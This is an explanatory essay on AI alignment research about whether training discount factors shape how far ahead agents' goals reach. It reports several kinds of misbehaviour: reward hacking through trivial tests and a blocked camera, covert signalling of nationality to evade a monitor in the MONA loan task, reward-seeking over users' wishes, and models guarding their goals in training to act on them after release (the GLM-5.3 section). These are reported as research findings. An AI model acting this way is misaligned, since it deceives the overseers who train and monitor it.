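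The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) wrote a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training for strategic reasons. One section, *Two concepts of an "episode"*, gives the example of a company that wants an AI to maximise long-term profit. Waiting a year to see each decision's result would take too long, so evaluators reward the AI immediately for decisions they expect to be profitable.

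Suppose one plan earns a million euros this quarter and loses five million over the next three years. A second plan costs a million this quarter and earns ten million later. An evaluator who judges both correctly gives 1 point for the second plan and 0 for the first. The agent receives the point on the next step, so training favours the second plan even at γ = 0, where the effective horizon is a single step.

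The AI might learn to seek the evaluators' approval instead of profit. But if the evaluators are hard enough to fool, the policy with the highest reward could be one that aims at long-term profit itself. Carlsmith compares this to working for a perceptive supervisor. An employee who simply pursues the company's long-term profit can do as well in performance reviews as one who keeps thinking about the supervisor. They can even do better, because they waste no effort thinking about the supervisor.

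However, forecasts are less precise than results. Evaluators may correctly expect a plan to make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to others. Carlsmith therefore thinks that this kind of training could accidentally produce a long-term goal that differs from the intended one.

Many reward functions contain forecasts of this kind. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, OpenAI Five earned points for collecting resources, which matter in Dota 2 because they help a team win later. Even with its initial horizon of 60 seconds, the agent had a reason to gather resources that might help it win half an hour later. More generally, Pitis's theorem shows that if a policy is optimal under his axioms,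 suitable rewards can make it optimal at any discount factor below 1.

Developers also choose between finished agents, and this choice need not involve γ. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of the strategy game StarCraft, learning as they go. The developers keep the one that plays best in the last game. If an agent could improve its last game by sacrificing reward in earlier ones, this selection would favour agents that did so, even if each agent's learning algorithm ignored everything after the current game.

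Such selection probably has little influence. Picking one agent in 1,000 provides only about 10 bits of information, while the learning algorithm can adjust an agent's parameters many times during its games. Carlsmith mentions an even looser form of selection, in which researchers try different algorithms and keep those that work best. He considers it weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely a model is to develop dangerous long-term goals.

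### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith uses the word "episode" in two senses. The intuitive episode is whatever unit developers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which its consequences can directly influence the training updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because no update could depend on anything that happened after 1 July.

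What a developer regards as an episode can differ in length from the period over which training pushes a model to do well. A developer might regard each token that a language model predicts as an episode. But the model's internal processing of one token also feeds into its predictions of later ones, so training shapes that processing to help with the later predictions too. In some other systems, an action in one episode can affect rewards in the next. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that the choice of algorithm then influences whether an agent learns to give up reward now for more reward in a later episode.

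Within the incentivized episode, the discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later consequences. Consequences after the episode ends have no direct influence on training. For example, if the episode lasts ten steps, a consequence 50 steps after an action has no direct effect, even though γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps.

Carlsmith's essay defines the "incentivized episode" so that training does not directly push the model to care about consequences after it ends. A commenter objected that this concept is confused, because a definition can settle which events cause the updates but not which motives the updates produce. The commenter suggested calling it the "incentivizing episode" instead.

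The commenter's example assumes that developers have excellent tools for reading a network's internal states. They could then reward patterns that indicate concern about events after a certain date. Everything that caused the updates would happen within the episode, but the developers would be training directly for a longer-range motive.

The objection is right about what the definition can establish. An event in 2030 cannot cause an update in 2026, but a model trained in 2026 could still have goals about what happens in 2030. Carlsmith concedes part of the point. In the profit example, he finds it natural to say that training directly pushes the model toward the longer-term goal. He still calls it a beyond-episode goal because it concerns outcomes later than anything that could have influenced the updates, and he acknowledges that a precise definition would be hard to give.

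### Two goals that earn the same coins

Now suppose that evaluators make no forecasts and reward only the gold coins an agent collects within ten minutes. Carlsmith points out that the agent could still learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. Whether this goal would affect its training reward depends on the choices it meets:

| Choice | Agent that wants coins within ten minutes | Agent that wants coins over all time |
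|---|---|---|
| 5 coins or 3 coins, both available now | Takes 5 | Takes 5 |
| 5 coins now, or a mine that yields 100 coins in an hour | Takes 5 | Builds the mine and gets no reward |

If training includes only choices of the first type, both agents act alike and earn the same reward. Lowering γ would favour quicker routes to the coins, but an agent with either goal could learn those. The agent's goal then depends on other factors, such as which goal is simpler for the network to represent.

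One reason to expect the longer goal is that goals usually have no time limit. Someone who has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still want to know the answer after the time is up. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained under the same limit could learn to want the problem solved, with no deadline.

However, a goal without a deadline need not be long-range. A model might care that its answer is honest but not care what the answer leads to. It would then have no reason to influence later events, even though its goal has no time limit.

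Even if an agent learns a time limit, it may measure the limit in steps rather than minutes. An assistant that had 100 clicks for each training task might learn to finish within 100 clicks, which could take a minute or, if the user replies slowly, a week. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because only a limit in calendar time would reliably keep a goal within the episode. The discount factor also applies per step, so training this assistant with γ = 0.99 per click would not set a limit in calendar time either.

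Human evolution shows that long-range goals can arise without direct selection for them. Life has existed for only a few billion years, so natural selection cannot have depended on what happens a trillion years from now. Yet some people try to influence the future on that scale. Carlsmith is wary of using this as evidence about what AI systems will do, because people tend to reach such goals through deliberate reflection on ethics, which many never attempt. Those who reflect often choose short-term goals anyway.

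### Reward as a cause of behaviour

An agent may also not value reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) considers a robot that receives a reward for putting trash in a can. A policy gradient algorithm makes that behaviour more likely by strengthening, for example, the parts of the network that recognise trash and reach for it. The robot can learn to tidy up without ever representing the reward.

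One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. But if the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

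During training, γ determines how strongly a reward reinforces earlier actions. At γ = 0.9, an action taken ten steps before the rewarded one gets about 35% as much credit for that reward as the rewarded action does. Once both actions have become habits, the network doesn't need to store that percentage. A policy trained with PPO chooses actions without the discounted value estimates used in training. A Q-learning agent still uses its discounted estimates to choose actions after training, so its behaviour reflects γ wherever those estimates are accurate.

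In a later essay, Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, still holds that reward is not automatically an agent's goal, but he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models learn about reward from their training text before reinforcement learning begins. If thinking about reward leads a model to successful actions, reinforcement learning can strengthen that kind of thinking. But he predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

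Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking, in a broader sense, can grow during training. They trained two copies of a language model on invented documents about programming style. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how much the model favors the grader's preference over the other authority's.

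Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Turner had already proposed a reason in 2022: many different tasks can reinforce thoughts about reward, while skills specific to one task are reinforced only by that task.

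Some agents may come to value what their training rewarded, but this does not show how far ahead they care. The test by Højmark and colleagues does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something later. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a model might instead want high reward for the current episode, strong reinforcement of each action, or to be deployed regardless of the reward it gets.

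### Where the inference has some force

Training does have some influence on how far ahead an agent's goals reach. Later consequences that have no effect on the updates cannot directly reinforce the agent's concern for them. And if a long-range goal leads an agent to give up reward, as when the coin collector builds a mine, training makes that behaviour less likely.

Carlsmith describes a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and instead writes an appeal for someone to solve it in the next century. Even if the appeal makes the problem more likely to be solved eventually, training penalises the model for writing it.

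Discounting applies similar pressure inside a long episode. Suppose the mine in the coin example yields its 100 coins k steps later, before the episode ends. Training still favours taking 5 coins now if

100γᵏ < 5

This is true for any delay of more than 298 steps at γ = 0.99. A lower γ therefore discourages agents from acting on long-range goals, as long as training includes choices where pursuing those goals reduces their discounted reward.

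Developers can add such choices deliberately. Carlsmith suggests offering an agent the chance to give up coins in the current episode for more coins later, and training it not to accept. This would work only if the choices were common and varied enough. If only one episode in 1,000 includes such a choice, developers get only about ten chances to correct the agent in 10,000 episodes. Carlsmith also warns that the method is less reliable once a model understands its training situation.

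These pressures partly support Shah's default prediction, which allows for exceptions. They also apply to longer episodes, since even month-long training cannot directly reinforce concern for the year five trillion. Carlsmith nonetheless has what he calls a hazy intuition that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because they give the agent more practice at reasoning about distant consequences.

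### Agents that plan with the discount factor

The inference works best for an agent that plans by comparing the discounted returns of possible futures each time it acts. Suppose the corridor robot has a map and a planning program. If an engineer changes γ from 0.9 to 0.5, the robot switches from the right exit to the left one without further training. A robot that had merely learned the habit of going right would keep going right.

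A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives AlphaZero as an example of an agent that optimises for reward. As it searches through possible continuations of a game, it favours moves whose estimated value plus an exploration bonus is high. Its value estimates are undiscounted, but a similar program could search for the highest value discounted by γ. That program's choices would reveal a time preference close to γ if it searched far enough ahead and estimated values accurately.

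Even so, a planner's γ limits only how long it will wait for a reward. If an evaluator immediately rewards each plan according to its forecast profit, a planner with γ = 0 will choose the plan with the highest forecast, even if the profit is three years away.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent plans. The same discussion includes a thought experiment in which two neural networks choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The first network receives no information about past rewards. It learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right lever, until further training changes its behavior.

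The second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. Once trained on the same kind of task, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then switches, even though its parameters no longer change. The network has learned a procedure for finding reward, although the training algorithm itself does not plan.

A learned procedure of this kind need not use the γ from the training code. The training discount factor affects which procedures earn the most credit, but if every lever gives its reward immediately, a procedure that takes into account only the next reward can do as well as one that takes into account the next thousand. An engineer would have to test the network on delayed rewards to tell the two procedures apart.

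### Impatience or brevity

Training with a discount factor can make agents finish sooner. At γ = 0.95, Ma and colleagues' smaller models took 9% and 20% fewer turns than the baseline, and the models that Ayoub and colleagues trained with discounting wrote shorter responses. These models may only have learned to be brief, even if an observer might call them impatient.

Ayoub and colleagues note that discounting in their setting can be interpreted as a small penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.9999 and a correct answer earns 1 point before discounting. The table compares this discounting with subtracting 0.0001 points per token and not discounting.

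| Length of correct response | Reward with γ = 0.9999 | Reward with a token charge |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.905 | 0.900 |

For correct answers, a per-token penalty creates almost the same incentive to be brief as discounting does, although the penalty doesn't depend on when the reward arrives. Unlike discounting, it also applies to wrong answers. Two models could learn the same concise style from these two methods, and it would be odd to call one impatient and the other thrifty just because their training used different formulas.

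The discount in these experiments also depended only on the number of reasoning tokens. A slower computer could have doubled the time until the answer appeared without changing the reward. Training therefore directly rewarded the models for using fewer tokens, but not for making events in the world happen sooner. Testing for impatience would require choices in which the delay varies independently of the number of tokens.

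### No discounting in a short episode

Training with γ = 1 also doesn't imply that an agent cares about the indefinite future. AlphaZero was trained with γ = 1, but nothing that happened after the end of a game affected its reward.

The same is true of most language models trained with reinforcement learning. Ayoub and colleagues limited responses to 786 tokens on grade-school problems and 2,048 on the harder MATH problems. With γ = 1, the formula for the effective horizon gives infinity, but a model that cared only about answering the current question correctly could earn full reward. A model trained this way might have longer-range motives for other reasons, such as the text it learned from earlier, but γ = 1 is not evidence of them.

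Lowering γ to 0.99 in such a task would also reveal little about how much the model cares about next week, because what the user does with the answer a week later would not affect the update at either value of γ.

### Reward in this episode or beyond it

A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong distinguishes two types of models that pursue reward. On-episode reward seekers want reward only for the current episode, while beyond-episode reward seekers want it for some larger "self", such as all copies of the model. The second type is probably more dangerous because it has a reason to influence events after its own task is over.

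A model might start out seeing all its copies as a single self. Much of the text it learns from refers to an AI system by one name, as if its copies were one individual, and developers often train models to have a consistent character. If episodes never affect one another, wanting reward for other copies need not reduce the model's own reward, so reinforcement learning may leave this motive in place. According to the analysis, episodes in current training don't seem to affect one another.

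This could change if several copies of a model train together on one software project and each earns reward for its own part. A copy that neglects its part to help another loses reward, so training favours on-episode motives. Thinking about other episodes also wastes effort when it doesn't affect the current task. Because the two motives are so similar, a small change in what the model regards as itself could turn one into the other.

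Because of that similarity, a model could also drift toward beyond-episode motives after training. Developers' decisions about which models to release might favour these motives too, since a model that cares about later episodes, unlike an on-episode seeker, has a stake in being deployed.

For the near future, and considering only these types of reward seeker, the analysis tentatively gives on-episode seekers a 55% probability and beyond-episode seekers 45%. The 45% is split between models that would accept less short-term reward to keep their motives from changing (25%) and models that would not (20%). These numbers are personal judgments, based partly on the expectation that some interaction between episodes will soon be common and that a model's sense of self is easy to change.

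None of these reasons depends on the value of γ. According to the analysis, a model that seeks reward beyond the current episode could still be short-sighted in calendar time. It might want reward for every copy of itself running today and care little about next month.

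## Experiments on the time horizons of trained agents

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained agents with γ = 0 on a very simple game, and some of them gave up immediate reward to get more later. If the training discount factor determined how far ahead an agent's motives reach, none of them would have done this.

### Cooperation at γ = 0

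The game adapts the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Here the agent plays against itself from one step to the next. On each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that action and the one before it:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

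Each defection adds half a point to the reward on the current step and subtracts one point from the reward on the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return if the next reward has a weight of more than one half. With γ = 0, the next reward has no weight, so training should favour defection.

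Agents trained at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, almost always learned to defect. Their policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting.

Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, changed the result. At regular intervals, it scores each learner by its latest reward, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Although each learner still used REINFORCE with γ = 0 and the rewards were the same, agents in large populations with frequent copying often cooperated more than they defected.

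Krueger and colleagues proposed two explanations and tested them separately. One is that an outer algorithm can favour agents that do well over several steps. To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm, which adjusted the agents to maximise their total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. Their own γ was still 0, but the outer algorithm gave weight to later rewards.

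This can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training also produced cooperation when it copied agents after every step based only on that step's reward. The other explanation is that past and present actions are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and that earlier cooperation raises its current reward.

Suppose five agents always cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the algorithm replaces one of the others with a copy of it. But from its second step of defecting onward, a defector earns −0.5 while the cooperators still earn 0, so the algorithm soon replaces the defectors with copies of cooperators.

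The same correlation can mislead Q-learning even without a population. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly receives −0.5 for repeated defection and 0 for repeated cooperation. Whenever its estimate for defecting exceeds its estimate for cooperating, it defects several times in a row, receives −0.5 for each repetition, and lowers its estimate for defecting again.

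In three of the first five runs, Q-learning agents with γ = 0 cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. In a larger set, only 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated. The researchers had given each agent one artificial memory of losing half a point by defecting and had set its previous action to cooperation. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues could remove most of the cooperation with context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the game. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner takes its place. Swapping usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, although as much as 20% remained with ten learners and copying after every step. With Q-learning and swapping, no run produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

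In a more complicated simulation of a news site, a program learned to predict which type of article a user would click, and the articles it displayed changed users' interests and their loyalty to the site. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes.

An agent whose policy is a single number can't represent the future, so its cooperation doesn't show that it cares about later rewards. The experiment instead challenges the assumption that γ determines which behaviour training favours, which is an earlier step in the argument from γ to an agent's motives. Carlsmith expected selection among finished agents to have little influence. Population-based training selects agents repeatedly during a run and copies their parameters, so it has much more influence, especially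 over such a simple policy.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses short-sighted training to prevent some forms of reward hacking, where an agent scores highly in a way its designers would not want. The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, expects agents trained on short episodes to have mostly short-range goals.

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains an agent by crediting each action only with the reward that immediately follows it, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. That reward includes an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what happens.

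In two of the three experiments, the researchers trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model on two-step tasks. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the second step reinforce the first action.

In a programming task, the model first wrote test cases and then a program that had to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which even a bad program could pass. It earned more reward than the MONA model but wrote worse programs, as measured by better tests that the model had not seen.

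In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision based on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

Ordinary training led the model to covertly signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more sceptically for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities in the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. Under MONA, signalling the nationality earned no reward on the first step, so training did not reinforce it.

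The third experiment varied the horizon more gradually. An agent in a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw a box go in. Each box earned a point. The agent could cheat by using a box to block the camera's view and then pushing both in. Instead of using a discount factor, the researchers made training ignore everything after a certain number of steps, and they varied that number.

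When the approval was accurate, agents with a short horizon pushed in one box as intended, while those with a long horizon learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to solve the task but too short for it to learn to cheat.

Good approval can therefore replace much of the foresight that γ = 0 removes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected return under the best policy from the next state onward, an agent trained only on immediate rewards learns the best policy for the whole task. Approval in the language-model experiments involved much less foresight. In the loan task, for example, approval for the rewritten text depended mostly on whether the text mentioned nationality.

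How the overseer forms its judgment also matters. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. Training still credited each action only with its immediate reward, but the model being trained again learned to signal nationality through its tone. This happened because basing approval on observed results restored the incentive that short-sighted training was supposed to remove.

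MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as a program that recognises each test and returns a memorised answer. A model trained with MONA could also still pursue a longer scheme for reasons unrelated to that training. The discount factor used in Gemini's extensive earlier training is unknown. The experiments show that short-sighted training can stop a model from learning certain plans, but they did not test how far into the future the model's goals extended.

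### Longer tasks than in training

An agent may also be able to complete tasks much longer than those it trained on. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals up to 10 metres away and then tested it on more distant ones. Some algorithms still had considerable success at the longer distances, although none generalised perfectly.

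The researchers measure the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. In a simpler navigation task, the best neural-network method kept about 80%, and several others kept about 50%. If these shares stayed constant over three doublings, to eight times the distance, the best method would keep about 51% of its original success rate and the others about 13%.

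The best method, CMD-1, estimates distances in a form that always satisfies the triangle inequality, so a route through an intermediate point is never shorter than the direct distance. The best first move toward a far goal is often also the best first move toward a nearer point on the way. An agent that recognises this can use what it learned on short trips to begin a long one, and do the same again at each point it reaches.

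CMD-1's distance uses a discount factor, but this does not set a maximum range. In a task without randomness, the formula reduces to

distance = number of steps × ln(1/γ)

At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. The corresponding distance, which is the negative natural logarithm of that weight, is 10.05. One step closer, it is 10.04. The agent can still tell which direction is better if its estimates are accurate enough. Changing γ multiplies all the distances by the same number, so the shortest route stays the same.

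Myers and colleagues tested the robot's competence, not its preferences. The experimenter chose each goal, so the robot never had to decide whether a distant goal was worth the wait. To measure its time preference, they would have had to offer it a choice, such as 1 point at a nearby goal or 2 points at a farther one. A robot may always choose the nearer goal even if it can reliably reach both, but one that often fails on long trips may choose the nearer goal for that reason and only look impatient.

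### Asking language models to choose between dates

Researchers can present a language model with such choices in words. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between $1,000 now and another amount after 1 to 60 months. The later amount ranged from half the immediate one to 30 times as much. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later amount that the model would value as much as $1,000 now. If that was $2,000 after a year, for example, the model gave a dollar a year away half the weight of a dollar now.

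GPT-4o's discount weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve and did not fit exponential discounting, which has a constant δ. Among the models tested, hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis, so these results don't show how common a stable time preference is.

They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbolic curve eventually falls more slowly than an exponential one. But the shape of the curve does not determine how patient a model is over a given period. A hyperbolic discounter that halves the weight of a reward after one month gives it a weight of 0.016 after 60 months, while an exponential discounter with a δ of 0.99 per month gives it 0.55.

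The hyperbolic shape also makes it unlikely that GPT-4o adopted its training discount factor as a time preference. That factor is unknown, but no constant γ produces a hyperbolic curve. GPT-4o more likely learned this pattern from text written by people, who often discount hyperbolically.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller amounts sooner. When asked about its answer, it wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. Models' explanations of their own answers are weak evidence, but this one is plausible because the test closely resembles a well-known psychology experiment.

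Imitation of people would not explain every result, however. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and money later. It measures discounting by a number k, where

value now = amount/(1 + k × delay in days)

The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a delayed reward loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people. When asked to reason step by step, a model with 4 billion parameters became less patient and one with 8 billion became more patient.

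The researchers also tested whether models could account for a deadline. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and specified when the outcome would count. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, still chose the larger payment about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared.

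Without a deadline, the same model's preference stayed stable when the researchers swapped the order of the options. A stable answer to one type of question therefore did not mean that the model could reason consistently about time. Of the 30 models tested, only advanced commercial ones, including o3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some smaller Claude models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models appeared to use a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines.

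*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found more widespread inconsistency. It had models choose between a smaller amount sooner and a larger amount later, with the later amount around 25, 55 or 85 dollars. A model with a normal time preference should become more willing to wait as the extra payment grows and less willing as the delay increases. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

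A good test should check that an agent's choices are consistent before estimating its discount rate. *EconEvals* (2025) asks the model each question 20 times, reversing the order of the answers in half of the trials, and calculates an implied annual interest rate only if the choices are consistent enough. A separate test tells the model which interest rate to use, which helps distinguish an unusual preference from an inability to do the calculation.

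Neither the curves nor the questionnaire scores can be compared with a known training discount factor. If the developers used γ = 1, as is usual for language models, steep discounting in these tests must have come from something other than the discount factor.

### From stated choices to actions

A model's stated willingness to wait for a larger payment may not predict whether it will wait for a better result when working on a task. *Utility Engineering* provides some evidence that models' stated preferences predict their other answers. The researchers used simple choices to estimate how much models valued various outcomes, then asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. However, both parts of the test relied on verbal answers, and neither required the model to give anything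 up.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar link inside Qwen3-4B. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with long-term choices and strengthened it while the model was running. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term choice by about 3.4. The model's free-form answers also shifted from urgent problems to longer-term strategy. Its answers about dates and its written plans therefore seem to depend partly on the same internal processes, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

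There are also reasons to expect a model's actions to differ from what it says. The LessWrong essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action will cause from giving that knowledge weight when choosing. A model may be able to explain in detail how a company recovers from a cyberattack, yet ignore those consequences after struggling for a long time to get past an obstacle. The essay argues that recent incidents provide some evidence of this. A questionnaire would detect the knowledge but could miss how little it affects the model's actions.

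Researchers can reduce this gap by making the model wait. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiments, which tested whether children would hold out for a larger treat. Models go through a simulated wait minute by minute, alongside other agents, rather than stating a preference once. This tests whether a model sticks to its decision. But simulated minutes need not take any real time, so a model could pass by repeating the same answer.

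### GLM-5.3 and future models

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally considers in its written reasoning how its current actions could affect later models through training. For example, it sometimes reasons that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely in future. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts from standard tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

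The model sometimes considers effects beyond the current episode when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning, and it appeared in tasks that mentioned neither training nor future models. The discount factor used to train the model is unknown.

Højmark and Newman worry that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals. It could behave well during training so that training does not change its goals, then act on them after release. In the examples they found, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it thought its developers wanted. They also say they need to study this behaviour throughout training, where it matters most, and not only in the finished model.

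Their best guess is that the reasoning developed from reward-seeking and "metagaming", in which a model tries to work out what a test or training task rewards. OpenAI observed elaborate metagaming in one of its models by the end of reinforcement learning to improve capabilities. It was sometimes hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model that often thinks about what its current task rewards might then consider how that reward will affect later models.

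This explanation would leave GLM-5.3's motives uncertain. It might care about future models for their own sake, or it might have learned that sounding responsible earns a higher score. Written reasoning can show that a model can think about events after the episode. To learn how much the model values those events, the researchers would need to change them and see whether its choices changed.

### Varying only the discount factor

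None of these experiments varied only the training discount factor and then tested agents on choices with longer delays than those in training. Krueger and colleagues kept γ at 0 and changed other parts of the algorithm. Farquhar and colleagues changed the training horizon but tested agents on the same tasks used in training. The studies of language models compared finished systems whose training differed in many ways.

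A more direct experiment could train four groups of agents on choices between 1 point now and 2 points up to five steps later. Waiting is better at every discount factor from 0.95 to 1, so all four groups should learn to wait. The researchers could then offer the same rewards with much longer delays. If agents adopted their training discount factor as a time preference, they would choose as follows:

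| Training γ | 30 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Take 1 point | Take 1 point | Take 1 point |
| 0.99 | Wait | Take 1 point | Take 1 point |
| 0.999 | Wait | Wait | Take 1 point |
| 1 | Wait | Wait | Wait |

If all four groups made the same choices, γ would not have determined how they handled longer delays. They might all wait because they had learned to prefer the larger reward, or all refuse because the delays were unfamiliar.

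The agents would need to know the length of each delay and be able to wait that long. The researchers could check this by making the later reward the only option. They would also need many agents in each group, because Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents developed opposite habits under identical settings.
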